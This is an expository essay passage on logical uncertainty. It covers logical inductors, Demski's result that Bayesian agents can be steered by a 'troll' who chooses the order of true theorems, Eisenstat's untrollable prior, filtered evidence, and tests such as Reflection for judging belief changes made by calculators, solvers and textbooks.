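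The solution is to require that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. A trader then can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither. For example, suppose one trader wants 10 × (0.8 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means selling, and another wants 30 × (0.4 − p). Their combined order is 20 − 40p, which is zero at a price of 50 cents. At that price the first trader buys three shares and the second sells three. One of them will turn out to have lost money, but because their orders cancel, together they can't take any from the agent.

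With many sentences, a rule could raise the price of each by the number of shares the combined traders want to buy, or lower it by the number they want to sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined traders buy only shares that cost $1 and sell only shares that cost $0, so they can't profit. The exact prices may be irrational, so the agent searches for fractions close enough to them that the combined profit on day n is at most 1/2^n dollars in any world. Over all days, this comes to less than $1.

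The agent then has to combine infinitely many traders into one. It lists every polynomial-time trader and lets the kth one join on day k. It also gives each trader a budget of b dollars and shrinks any order that could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world. Since nobody knows in advance what budget a trader will need, the agent includes a copy for every whole number b and scales that copy's trades by 1/2^(k+b). After scaling, all the copies together can lose at most $2, so if one copy made unlimited profits, the combination would too. But the combination makes less than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

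This protection can be loose. A copy's scaled profit must be less than $3, which is the $1 the combination can make plus the $2 the other copies can lose. The fifth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, therefore makes less than 3 × 2^6 = $192. For the fiftieth trader with the same budget, the argument gives a limit of about $6.8 quadrillion.

In this construction the deductive process affects prices only through the traders and their budgets. When it adds a theorem to the list, it rules out the worlds in which the theorem is false. Traders that bought the theorem can no longer lose that money, so they can place larger orders, while those that sold it may go broke. Other traders buy the theorem if it costs less than $1. This trading raises the price, so the agent doesn't simply condition on the theorem as Ann did.

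### Patterns before proofs

From this one criterion Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long series of theorems, most of them by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property in question. For instance, the price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time. (The real trader has to do this continuously, which makes the proof longer.)

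The limiting prices are also coherent. Every theorem ends up with credence 1 and every refutable sentence with credence 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Otherwise, a trader could wait for the relevant theorem and then profit from the discrepancy every day. So the agent approaches certainty about every theorem, whereas standard theory assumes it is certain from the start. This convergence is not impressive by itself, because a program that gives every sentence credence 0 until it finds a proof would also get the theorems right eventually.

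That program can't predict theorems before their proofs appear. Suppose another program, given any number n, runs for a very long time and then prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove for all n at once that its output is one of these. Each particular case can still be proved by running the program to the end. The proof for n = 100 might have 2^100 characters, in which case the standard process wouldn't list it until day 2^100. Yet the price a logical inductor gives on day n to the statement that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n tends to $1 as n grows. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however long their proofs are.

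To see why, suppose the price of the nth statement on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one such share, wait for the proof, and make at least 5 cents. However long it waited between purchases, it could repeat this forever, so its profits would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

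The agent also learns how sentences are related. In our example, its credences on day n in the outputs 0, 1 and 2 for the nth input eventually sum to about 1, even if it can't tell which output is right. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction for an agent that has to judge what an unfamiliar program will do before it has a proof.

When there is no pattern to find, the agent's credences approach the frequency of true sentences. Take a sequence of positions in the decimal expansion of π that grows so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time, and for each position consider the sentence that the digit there is a 7. Suppose a tenth of these sentences are true, and no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite subset with a different proportion. Then the agent's credence in the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1.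 If the price kept dropping to 5 cents, a trader could buy at those times and collect $1 on a tenth of its shares, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. The assumption about π is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

This answers Wei Dai's 1999 question better than the coin on the floor does. Dai asked what entitles a bounded agent to a credence of 1/10 in each possible digit of π. If the agent's credences kept departing from 1/10, someone who knew no more about π than the agent could keep profiting from the error without end.

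Logical induction also deals with MacFie's problem of choosing a class of similar questions, at least for sequences, because a logical inductor has to do well on every class that a polynomial-time trader can pick out. Mathematicians have known a polynomial-time test for primality since 2002. So if a program supplies one number a day, the agent's credence on day n that the nth number is prime approaches the correct value, 0 or 1, as n grows.

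Other theorems concern what a logical inductor expects of its later credences. The agent observes nothing about the outside world in these theorems or in those above. Its credences change because it has more theorems and more time to compute.

### A faster theorem prover

A theorem prover is a computational aid, and this theory can represent one by treating its output as the deductive process. Suppose one agent uses the standard process, which on day n lists the theorems with proofs of at most n characters. A second agent has a faster prover, which on day n lists what the first agent's prover lists on day 2n. A sentence S whose shortest proof has 1,000 characters then reaches the first agent on day 1,000 and the second on day 500.

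Both agents end up with the same theorems, so if both are logical inductors, the theorem about coherence in the limit applies to each, and each agent's credence in S tends to 1. The theorem isn't stated in terms of faster provers, so applying it here is an inference.

In between, their credences can differ. On day 700, a world in which S is false may still be plausible for the first agent but not for the second. Suppose their credences in S are 0.6 and 0.97, and someone offers each a ticket for $8 that pays $10 if S is true. The first values the ticket at $6 and declines, while the second values it at $9.70 and buys. The faster prover has changed the conclusion on the deadline reading, with the deadline at day 700, but has only saved time on the limit reading.

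The figures of 0.6 and 0.97 are invented, and the theory doesn't guarantee any such gap. The second agent's price for S need not jump to $1 on day 500, because the theorem gives the price's limit but not how soon the price gets there. The gap could also be close to zero. If S says that a familiar program prints 0, 1 or 2 on its fortieth input, both agents may have learned the pattern and be nearly certain of S before either has a proof, so the faster prover adds little. It probably makes more difference for sentences that don't fit a pattern the agent has already learned.

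If the whole second agent ran twice as fast, and not only its prover, it would have on day 700 the credences that the first will have on day 1,400, and both would go through the same sequence of credences. This is roughly a p-speedup in Halpern and Pass's sense. If only the prover is faster, the traders on day 700 have the theorems of day 1,400 but the computing time of day 700, so the second agent may go through credences that the first never has. For S, and for anything else that the axioms settle, both agents' credences converge to the same value.

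### Sentences that the axioms leave open

If PA's axioms are true, PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence that PA is consistent. No prover will ever list such a sentence or its negation, so the argument about S doesn't apply to it.

The criterion does impose some conditions on the prices of sentences that the axioms leave open. If such a sentence costs 20 cents and its negation 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5, and one set of shares must be worth $10. The market has to correct such prices in the long run, even though neither sentence ever pays out through a proof.

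The limiting credence in U also can't be 0 or 1. Suppose the price tended to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend less than $1 in all and collect an unlimited number of shares. Since the axioms never refute U, there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market. The same argument applied to the negation of U shows that the price can't tend to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that if the shortest program that prints U has k bits, the limiting credence in U is at least C/2^k and at most 1 − C/2^k, where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on U.

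These are only bounds, and one can infer from two of the paper's theorems that the criterion doesn't fix the credence itself. The argument needs an extra letter b that appears in no axiom and no listed theorem, so that as far as the theory goes, b may be true or false. Take a logical inductor for the language that includes b, and suppose its limiting credences are 0.5 in U and 0.25 in "b is true and U is false". Now condition each day's credences on the sentence "if b, then U". This excludes the case where b is true and U is false, so the limiting credence in U rises to

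0.5/(1 − 0.25) = 0.67.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. But "if b, then U" doesn't constrain sentences that don't contain b, because a world can always satisfy it by making b false. A trader that deals only in those sentences faces the same plausible worlds as before. So if we delete b from the language, both the old and new prices meet the logical induction criterion for the original theory with the original list of theorems. One agent's credence in U tends to 0.5 and the other's to 0.67.

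Conditioning raises the limiting credence in U whatever the particular numbers are. The axioms don't rule out that b is true and U is false, so the limiting credence in this combination is always positive.

So the criterion doesn't require our two agents with different provers ever to agree about U. Whether a faster prover would make them differ depends on how they are built. In the construction above it plausibly could, because the list of theorems affects which traders have money, and those traders set the price of U. If so, the faster prover changes the conclusion even on the limit reading, although everything it lists is correct and the slower prover would eventually have listed it too. The order in which proofs arrive might have the same effect.

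### What no program can compute

One way to settle the open sentences correctly would be to require, as Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, that an agent's credence in a general claim approach 1 as it sees that the claim holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on. A logical inductor doesn't meet this requirement. If PA is consistent, PA can prove for each n that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, and the agent becomes certain of each of these statements in the limit. But its credence that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction stays below 1.

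Garrabrant and colleagues explain that a computable agent cannot avoid this, because no program can approximate credences that are coherent in the limit and satisfy Gaifman's condition.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* how inaccessible such credences are. They start from two demands that Hilary Putnam made of an inductive logic, a system for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a language. The language should be rich enough for science, which suggests that it should include arithmetic, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally to a computer. In 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir built a well-known system that gives every truth of arithmetic credence 1 and treats only the empirical part of the language as uncertain. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define that system's credences.

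Suppose there were such a formula. Every true sentence of arithmetic has credence 1 and every false one has credence 0, so we could use the formula to say "x has credence 1" and thereby define truth in arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Every computable function can be defined in arithmetic, so these credences are far from computable.

Gaifman and Snir knew about the problem and proposed to call a credence function definable if a formula defines its values on simple empirical sentences, such as reports of which balls in a series are red. Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic, which was to have credences in more complex sentences. They propose instead to require certainty only about what the axioms prove. Formulas of arithmetic can then define the credences, but still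 no program can compute them.

No program can compute, as precisely as we like, the credences that a logical inductor approaches in the limit. If one could, another program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in turn and add each sentence or its negation to a list, always choosing one that kept the credence of the whole list clearly above 0. The list would be consistent, extend PA and decide every question of arithmetic. By a strengthened form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can produce such a list.

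Although each day's prices are computable, the limits they approach are not. No program can calculate in general how close today's prices are to their limits, because the limits would then be computable as well. The agent can be sure that its credence in the twin prime conjecture will settle, but it has no general way of knowing whether this has already happened.

### The long run and the running time

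The criterion also doesn't require anything of the agent on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. For example, we could set every price to zero for the first million days. So we can't use the criterion to judge whether the first agent's credence in S on day 700 was reasonable, which is the question we face under the deadline reading.

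Even good credences can look badly calibrated for a long time. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster depends on a different hard-to-compute digit of π, and its sentences are all true if the digit is even and all false if it is odd. If the agent can't compute the digit in time, its credence in each sentence should be 0.5. But if the cluster of 1,000 turns out true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and an agent that gave them all a credence of 0.5 seems much too cautious. If the next cluster turns out false, the agent will seem much too confident. Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee only that if the proportion of true sentences among those given credences near 0.8 settles down in the long run, it settles at about 80%.

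The construction is also extremely slow. To find each day's prices, it tries finite lists of fractions one by one until one works, testing each list against every way of marking the relevant sentences true or false. For 100 sentences, there are 2^100 ways. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory, but its basic idea of rewarding accurate predictors and penalizing complex ones is now common in machine learning.

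A logical inductor also has no mechanism for choosing which questions to work on, a limitation that matters more for calculators and solvers. It assigns credences to whatever sentences the traders trade, whether or not the answers would affect any choice the agent has to make, and it can't assess whether a computation is worth the resources it uses. Watson needs the answer to one logic problem by noon, so an agent that will eventually have good credences about all of arithmetic isn't much help to him.

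Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer offer a partial reply in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which assesses an agent's choices instead of its credences in sentences. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, which can include bets on remote digits of π. For each decision, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. Simple programs called hypotheses also recommend options and predict rewards. The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it occasionally, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent learns to value a lottery at its expected reward, even when the lottery depends on a digit that is fixed but looks random to the agent.

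The ticket from the earlier example costs $2 and pays $10 if a remote digit of π is 7. Suppose the agent is offered a new one every day and can pay 50 cents to have the digit calculated first. One hypothesis recommends paying for the calculation and buying the ticket only if the digit is 7, and it predicts an average gain of 30 cents. When the agent tests this advice, the prediction proves accurate. Always declining would gain nothing, so the agent has to learn to do at least as well as the hypothesis. If the calculation costs $1, the same advice loses money on average, and the agent can reject it. This application to a calculator is an inference, but it requires only that "calculate, then choose" be treated as one of the options.

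The agent thus learns when a computation is worth running without first calculating its value, which avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. It also doesn't need a credence in every sentence of arithmetic. But it learns by trial and error over many similar decisions, and the theory's guarantees again apply only in the long run. If Moriarty threatened Watson every day with bombs that only stung, Watson would learn to look at the note. With a real bomb he has only one chance, and the theory doesn't help him decide.

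## How the order of proofs can steer beliefs

A helper who decides which theorems an agent sees first can influence the agent without lying to it. A logically omniscient agent is immune because it already knows every theorem. Any other agent sees some proofs before others, and the order can greatly affect what it believes. Abram Demski calls a helper who exploits this a troll. In a result he sums up as "all mathematicians are trollable", he proved that a large class of Bayesian agents have no defence against one.

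### Lowering a credence with true theorems

The simplest version of the result, mostly due to Scott Garrabrant, makes four assumptions about the agent. A program can compute its credences. The credences respect "and", "or" and "not", as those of Garber's agent did, although the agent may not know what else follows from the axioms of arithmetic. It gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) a credence above 0. And it conditions on each theorem that somebody proves to it. As Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), whoever picks the order of the theorems can push such an agent's credences up or down as far and as often as they like, "despite only saying true things".

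Suppose x is an open conjecture and t is a theorem that the agent hasn't seen proved. The agent has credence 1/2 in each and treats them as independent, so it gives 1/4 to each of four possibilities: both are true, only x is, only t is, or neither is. The troll now proves "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is one and any statement implies a theorem. The agent rules out the possibility that only x is true. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and x is true in one of them, so the agent's credence in x falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

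This reaction can be reasonable. The Banach–Tarski theorem shows that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may well become less confident in the axiom. But in the troll's case the surprising consequence, t, is true, and the agent doesn't know it. The troll lowers the agent's credence in x by proving only the weaker statement, that x implies t. If the troll went on to prove t itself, the agent would also rule out the possibility that neither x nor t is true, and its credence in x would return to 1/2.

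The troll can then repeat this with other theorems. Each proof halves the odds on x, so after five rounds they are 1 to 32 and the agent's credence in x is 3%. To raise the credence, the troll proves statements of the form "if x is false, then t", and each proof doubles the odds. Ten of these bring the odds to 32 to 1, a credence of 97%, and ten more proofs of the first kind bring the credence back to 3%.

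In general, the troll needs a theorem t to which the agent gives a credence of at most 1/2 on the assumption that x is true. Conditioning on "if x, then t" keeps only the part of the agent's credence in x where t is also true:

credence in (x and t) ≤ 1/2 × credence in x.

It removes nothing from the credence that x is false, so the odds on x fall by at least half.

There is always such a theorem. If there weren't, then assuming x, the agent would give every theorem a credence above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a credence below 1/2, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could therefore sort theorems from refutable sentences by computing the agent's credences. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, even if it may give any answer for sentences that are neither. The same argument applies to the agent's new credences after it has conditioned on the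 troll's first implication, so the troll can find another such theorem.

If x has a proof or a refutation, the swings stop when the agent sees it, but until then the agent may be almost certain of the wrong answer. Some sentences have neither, and Demski shows that the troll can keep the agent's credence in them swinging between values near 0 and near 1 forever.

Demski had hoped to avoid this with an agent that is certain that whatever is provable is true, and that conditions on t being provable instead of on t. The troll then has to lower the agent's credence in x indirectly, by using much the same trick to lower its credence that x is irrefutable. An agent that trusts proofs can't be more confident that x is true than that x is irrefutable, so its credence in x has to fall too.

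### Weak and predictable trolls

The troll doesn't need to halve the odds on x each time, so it could be a worry even though it might take a lot of computation to find theorems that the agent doubts so much. When it announces "if x, then t", it multiplies the odds on x by the agent's credence in t given x. If these factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each announcement does less than the one before, but 99 announcements still cut the odds to a hundredth, and more can bring them as close to zero as the troll likes. If the factors are instead 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the odds never fall below half their starting value. So an agent might seem safe if it learned quickly enough to expect what the troll was going to prove.

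In a follow-up, Demski showed that the agent can't learn quickly enough. His troll goes through all the theorems of PA in some order and announces "if x, then t" for each theorem t. The product of all the factors is the agent's credence, given x, that all these announcements are true. If it were positive, the agent would give positive credence to x and all the theorems of PA being true together. No coherent agent with computable credences can do that, for much the same reason that no program can sort theorems from refutable sentences, so the product is zero. The same troll defeats every agent of this kind, even one with a much faster computer that can predict each announcement almost perfectly.

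An agent can still protect itself by proving the theorems before the troll does, because it has nothing to learn from a theorem it already knows. But this works only if the agent follows its own order of proofs. If it chooses theorems by guessing what the troll will prove next, the troll still decides which theorems the agent looks at.

Demski worried less about malicious helpers than about the agent's own theorem prover, which might happen to find proofs in a misleading order. The troll stands for such an order, so the result applies even to aids whose makers never meant to mislead anyone.

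He also came to doubt the assumptions behind his own version. He had required the agent to condition on proofs because he thought an agent should react to a proof in a way its earlier self would endorse. He later decided that he had confused two kinds of endorsement. An agent can expect its later self to make good plans even if its current conditional credences don't match what its later self will believe. This happens when the later self will do calculations whose results the agent can't predict, which is normal for an agent that is uncertain about logic. If so, the agent may have good reason to change its credences by some rule other than conditioning, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

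### A random source of theorems

The theorem about free information doesn't protect the agent either, because it requires that the things the agent might learn form a partition, and the troll can choose among infinitely many true theorems. If somebody shows you blue balls from a pit of coloured ones, you need to know how they are choosing before you can infer anything about the rest. A participant in a discussion at MIRI told Demski that his agent was making the same kind of mistake by updating on a theorem without considering where it came from.

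Sam Eisenstat then found a prior (a set of starting credences) that does account for it. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes this prior. The agent imagines that a random process draws sentences one at a time. Each sentence S has a fixed positive chance μ(S) of being drawn, and these chances sum to 1. The process skips any sentence that contradicts earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and announces the others. The agent's credence in S is the probability that S is ever announced. When it sees a proof of S, it conditions on S having been, say, the seventh announcement.

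As long as the announcements haven't settled S, either S or its negation could come next. The agent's credence in S therefore always satisfies

μ(S) ≤ credence in S ≤ 1 − μ(not S).

Suppose x and its negation each have a chance of 0.1, and no other sentence bears on x. The agent's credence in x is then 0.5, because either is equally likely to come up first. Now the troll announces "if x, then t". Drawing the negation of t would now refute x as well. If that negation has a chance of 0.05, the credence in x falls to no less than

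0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.4.

The troll can add any number of threats of this kind, but their probabilities can't total more than 0.8, so the credence in x never falls below 0.1. The earlier agent's credence had fallen to 0.03 after five announcements.

The swings also die out. We can rank all sentences by their chance of being drawn and go far enough down the list that those remaining have a combined chance of only 0.001. Only finitely many sentences are above that point, so eventually the troll will have announced everything it ever will about how they are related. After that, a new announcement can affect the credence in x only through the remaining sentences. The chance that the process draws one of those before it draws x or its negation is at most 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%, so the credence in x can hardly move any more. We can make this bound as small as we like by going further down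 the list.

The limit of the agent's beliefs depends only on which sentences it eventually sees, not on their order. The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two of Eisenstat's agents have the same prior, but one has a faster theorem prover. In the limit, they agree about every sentence, even one that the axioms leave open, such as the consistency of PA. On the limit reading, the faster prover is therefore purely a speed-up aid for these agents.

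But this protection is weak for most sentences. Since the chances sum to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 1%. Apart from those sentences and their negations, the bounds allow a credence to swing between 1% and 99% before it settles. For any tolerance, the prior rules out larger swings for only finitely many sentences. It is also hard to say which sentences should get high chances. A claim about all whole numbers has infinitely many instances that look equally important, and only a few of them can have a high chance.

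An agent with this prior also never learns anything about the troll. After a million announcements that all count against x, it still expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski calls the prior "dumb". If a simple law governs everything the agent has seen, the agent assumes it will eventually hear the law announced, rather than inferring it from the instances. Hardy learned to trust Ramanujan's formulas before he had proofs of them, which Eisenstat's agent can't do. Its credences are hard to manipulate largely because no kind of evidence moves them much.

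### A logical inductor and a troll

A logical inductor does learn patterns, and it has some protection against trolls. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their construction works for any deductive process, meaning any computable list of sentences that only grows. So even if a troll writes the list, the inductor's credence in every sentence still converges, provided the list is consistent. The trollability theorem doesn't apply because a logical inductor's credences needn't be coherent on any particular day and it doesn't simply condition on theorems.

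The phrase "any deductive process" even seems to cover a troll that watches the prices and reacts to them. If the troll is a program, then the troll and the agent running together produce a single computable list. Later entries can depend on today's prices without causing a problem, because the agent's construction uses only the entries that have arrived by the current day. Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss trolls in these terms, so this is an inference from how the construction works.

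Convergence means that the number of large swings is finite, but it can be enormous. The trader that buys x below 40 cents and sells it above 60 cents makes at least 20 cents per swing. If it is fifth on the agent's list of traders and has a budget of $1, the earlier bound limits its profit to $192, so the price can swing like this at most 960 times. If it is fiftieth, the same argument allows about 34 quadrillion swings. Somebody who consults the agent on a particular day can't tell whether the price is in the middle of a swing.

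Convergence also doesn't determine the price's limit if the axioms neither prove nor disprove x. A troll may then be able to influence that limit through the order of the list, and a faster prover might do the same.

Omitting theorems does more harm than delaying them. Suppose the twin prime conjecture has a proof, but the troll never lists the conjecture or anything that implies it by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world in which the conjecture is false then stays plausible forever, and the agent's credence in the conjecture settles somewhere below 1, even though everything on the list is true and the agent has made no mistake. Eisenstat's prior has the same problem, since it is independent of the order only for a fixed set of announcements.

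### Evidence that someone else selects

The problem is familiar outside mathematics. LessWrong defines *filtered evidence* as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a clever arguer whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The law requires his statements to be true, but he doesn't have to tell you everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones.

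The standard Bayesian advice is to condition on his telling you about the stamp, not just on the stamp. The Monty Hall problem shows why this matters. A prize is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is and always opens another door with a goat behind it, opens door 3. If you condition only on there being a goat behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/2. But the host had to open door 3 if the prize was behind door 2, whereas he could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he chooses at random when he can, conditioning on his opening door 3 gives door 2 a probability of 2/3, so you should switch.

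To follow this advice, a listener needs credences about what the speaker will say. Demski argues that this can be impossibly hard, even when the speaker is easy to predict from one moment to the next. He considers a listener that meets four conditions:

- It gives some credence to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a program could generate.
- It believes that the speaker is honest, so it has credence 1 in a statement given that the speaker makes it.
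- Its credences in a statement and its negation never sum to more than 1.
- A program can compute its credences.

Demski argues that no Bayesian listener can meet all four conditions. Suppose the speaker starts to recite the theorems of PA. After enough of them, the listener becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually state every theorem. Since the listener believes the speaker, it must already have a credence above 1/2 in every theorem, and therefore below 1/2 in every refutable sentence. A program could then use these credences to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. Demski labels the claim "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and says that the first condition may need tightening, so the claim is less firmly established than the trollability theorem.

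The argument requires the listener to know that a statement and its negation aren't both true, but not how "and" works. The difficulty comes from having to believe today whatever an honest speaker will say eventually. One commenter on the post attributed it to the word "eventually" and suggested a listener that trusts the speaker only about what it will say in the next 1,000 steps. Such a listener can do well with partial hypotheses that don't predict everything. Demski thought this promising but unsatisfying, because the listener still couldn't entertain the simple idea that the speaker is always honest. Another commenter doubted that the result had much to do with selection, since the listener would have the same trouble with any process whose whole future output it had to reason about. Demski largely conceded this and agreed that it would be better to present the argument as evidence that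 nobody can give Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn.

In the same discussion, Demski connected the argument to what he calls calculator or notepad problems, in which a reasoner relies on computing power outside its own mind. If a coherent agent is highly confident in the simple belief that a theorem prover's answers are correct, and knows that the prover will eventually reach every theorem, the agent must be highly confident in all those theorems before the prover finds them. People trust their calculators without this foresight, so their credences must be less coherent than the Bayesian ideal requires.

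A logical inductor avoids the problem by being incoherent in this way. It receives each sentence with no record of who supplied it or why, but Demski expects it would still learn to switch doors in the Monty Hall problem, because a trader could otherwise profit at its expense. As with the rest of its good behavior, it would have to learn this over many rounds, and it might do badly in the first thousand.

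### Accurate but selective solvers and textbooks

Checking every line of every proof does not protect a reader from a troll, because every line is correct. Dai suggested that an AI could use a SAT solver by verifying its answers. This would protect the AI against false answers but not selective ones, as Christiano's remark about powerful adversaries suggests.

Whether the selection does lasting harm depends on the question and on when the agent has to act. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if x is true. At a credence of 0.5, the ticket is worth $5 and the agent buys it. If a helper first proves an implication "if x, then t", the agent's credence falls to 1/3, the ticket is worth $3.33 and the agent declines. If a proof of x arrives a week later, the agent's belief recovers, but it is too late to buy the ticket. The helper has changed the agent's decision at the deadline but not its eventual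 belief about x. If the axioms leave x open, no proof of x or its negation will arrive to undo the effect. An agent that conditions may then never settle on a credence, and even a logical inductor may settle on a different one.

A solver that works on whatever formula the user gives it lets the user choose most of the order in which things are proved. That is an advantage over a textbook, whose author chooses what to prove and in what order. But users can also ask questions in a misleading order, so the danger that worried Demski most remains. Dai argued that, given enough time, the reader of a relativity textbook would have worked out its contents herself. She might well have derived the same theorems, but not necessarily in the same order, and on open questions the order can affect her beliefs in ways that more time won't undo.

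The theorems give little information about how often this happens. They show that a misleading order exists, and the simple troll example shows that even an obvious order can mislead. But the troll's order consists of implications that hardly anyone would bother to prove. Demski hoped that agents that condition on proofs might still converge for a broad class of more natural orders, but he couldn't show it. For an agent using an ordinary solver or textbook, the most practical defence is probably the same one that defeats the troll in the first example, asking whether t is true whenever somebody offers a proof that x implies t.

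## Tests for whether a change made by computation is acceptable

Ann's calculator moved her credence that 8,051 is prime from 0.6 to 0. The troll moved an agent's credence in x from 1/2 to 1/3. Both changes came from true statements, yet most people would welcome the first change and resent the second. Computation will change a bounded agent's beliefs anyway, so the agent needs a way to tell such cases apart, preferably before it consults the tool.

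Three tests are obvious candidates. An aid passes the limit test if, given unlimited further thought, the agent would reach the same conclusion with or without the aid. The sequence test is stricter, and an aid passes only if the agent goes through the same belief states in the same order as it would have alone, but faster. The expected-update condition requires the agent's credence before using the aid to equal the credence it expects, on average, to have afterwards. Unlike the other two tests, it doesn't depend on what the agent would have concluded alone.

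### Three tests on three tools

To apply the limit test to her calculator, Ann has to know that her trial division would end with the right factors and that the calculator shows the right factors too, but she doesn't have to know what they are. The same reasoning applies to a SAT solver that reports whether a formula has a solution, since checking 2^100 assignments would take impractically long but would end. It doesn't apply to which solution the user adopts, and the difference in the school secretary's timetable would have been permanent. Nobody has the knowledge needed to apply the test to a textbook, because a reader would have to know whether her own thoughts about space and time would ever settle if she could think forever, and where they would end up.

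The calculator fails the sequence test. Working alone, Ann would have tried 17, 19, 23 and so on, and her credence that 8,051 is prime would have risen with each failure, to about 0.96 after she tried 79. It would have dropped to 0 only when she tried 83. The calculator takes her credence straight to 0, and she has little reason to regret skipping the states in which she would have been most confident of a falsehood. A solver that searches in a different order from its user also fails, and so does nearly every textbook. A faster chip running the agent's own program passes, and the agent can establish this knowing only that the chip executes the same instructions. Any aid that passes the sequence test also passes the limit test, but it preserves the agent's mistakes.

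Ann can check the expected-update condition using only her present opinions about the number and the calculator. If she trusts the calculator, she gives probability 0.6 to ending up with credence 1 and probability 0.4 to ending up with credence 0. Her expected credence is therefore 0.6, which equals her present credence, so the calculator meets the condition.

Suppose someone uses a solver with a time limit to check whether a formula has a solution, and her credence that it has one is 0.5. She expects the solver to find a solution with probability 0.4, to prove that there is none with probability 0.3, and to run out of time with probability 0.3. If she planned to stay at 0.5 after a timeout, her expected later credence would be 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is higher than her current credence. To meet the condition, she has to treat a timeout as evidence against a solution and drop to 1/3,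 since 0.4 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.5.

A textbook reader can't list everything she might come to believe, but she may know that the author is persuasive enough to raise her credence in a disputed claim from 0.5 to 0.9, whether or not the claim is true. Her expected later credence is then 0.9 rather than her current 0.5, so she can tell before reading the book that it fails the test.

### Reflection and the Sirens

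The expected-update condition is a close relative of a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called Reflection. According to Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, the principle is that agents should treat their future selves as experts. Spohn (2023) gives a formal version, which in slightly simpler notation is

P_now(A, given that P_later is π) = π(A),

where A is a statement and π is one of the sets of credences the agent might have later. Averaging over the possible values of π gives the expected-update condition. Someone who thinks that her later credence in A is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 should have a credence of 0.6 now.

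The expected-update condition, which requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences he expects to have later, is weaker than Reflection. For example, someone might own a device with two lamps, marked "prime" and "composite", that are wired the wrong way round. He knows this now, but expects to have forgotten it by the time he uses the device, and he will then believe whatever the lamps show. If his credence that a number is prime is 0.5, he expects to end up at 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so he meets the expected-update condition, even though he expects his later belief to be wrong whichever lamp lights. He violates Reflection, which requires his present credence that the number is prime, given that he will later be certain it is, to be 1. That credence is 0.

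*Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts how van Fraassen defended the principle in *Belief and the Will* with a betting argument that uses bets placed at different times. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A today and is sure that it will be 0.5 tomorrow. Today she pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and tomorrow she sells it back for 50 cents. She loses 10 cents whether or not A is true, and a bookmaker who knew only her credences could have planned both trades.

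David Christensen and others attacked the Reflection principle. Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Suppose Ulysses now has a credence of 0.01 that steering towards the Sirens is safe, and expects it to rise to 0.95 once he hears them. Under Reflection, he should adopt 0.95 immediately, which is absurd. According to Briggs, people sometimes think this threatens conditioning too, because the same kind of betting argument supports both, and an argument that can lead to a false principle is a weak reason to condition.

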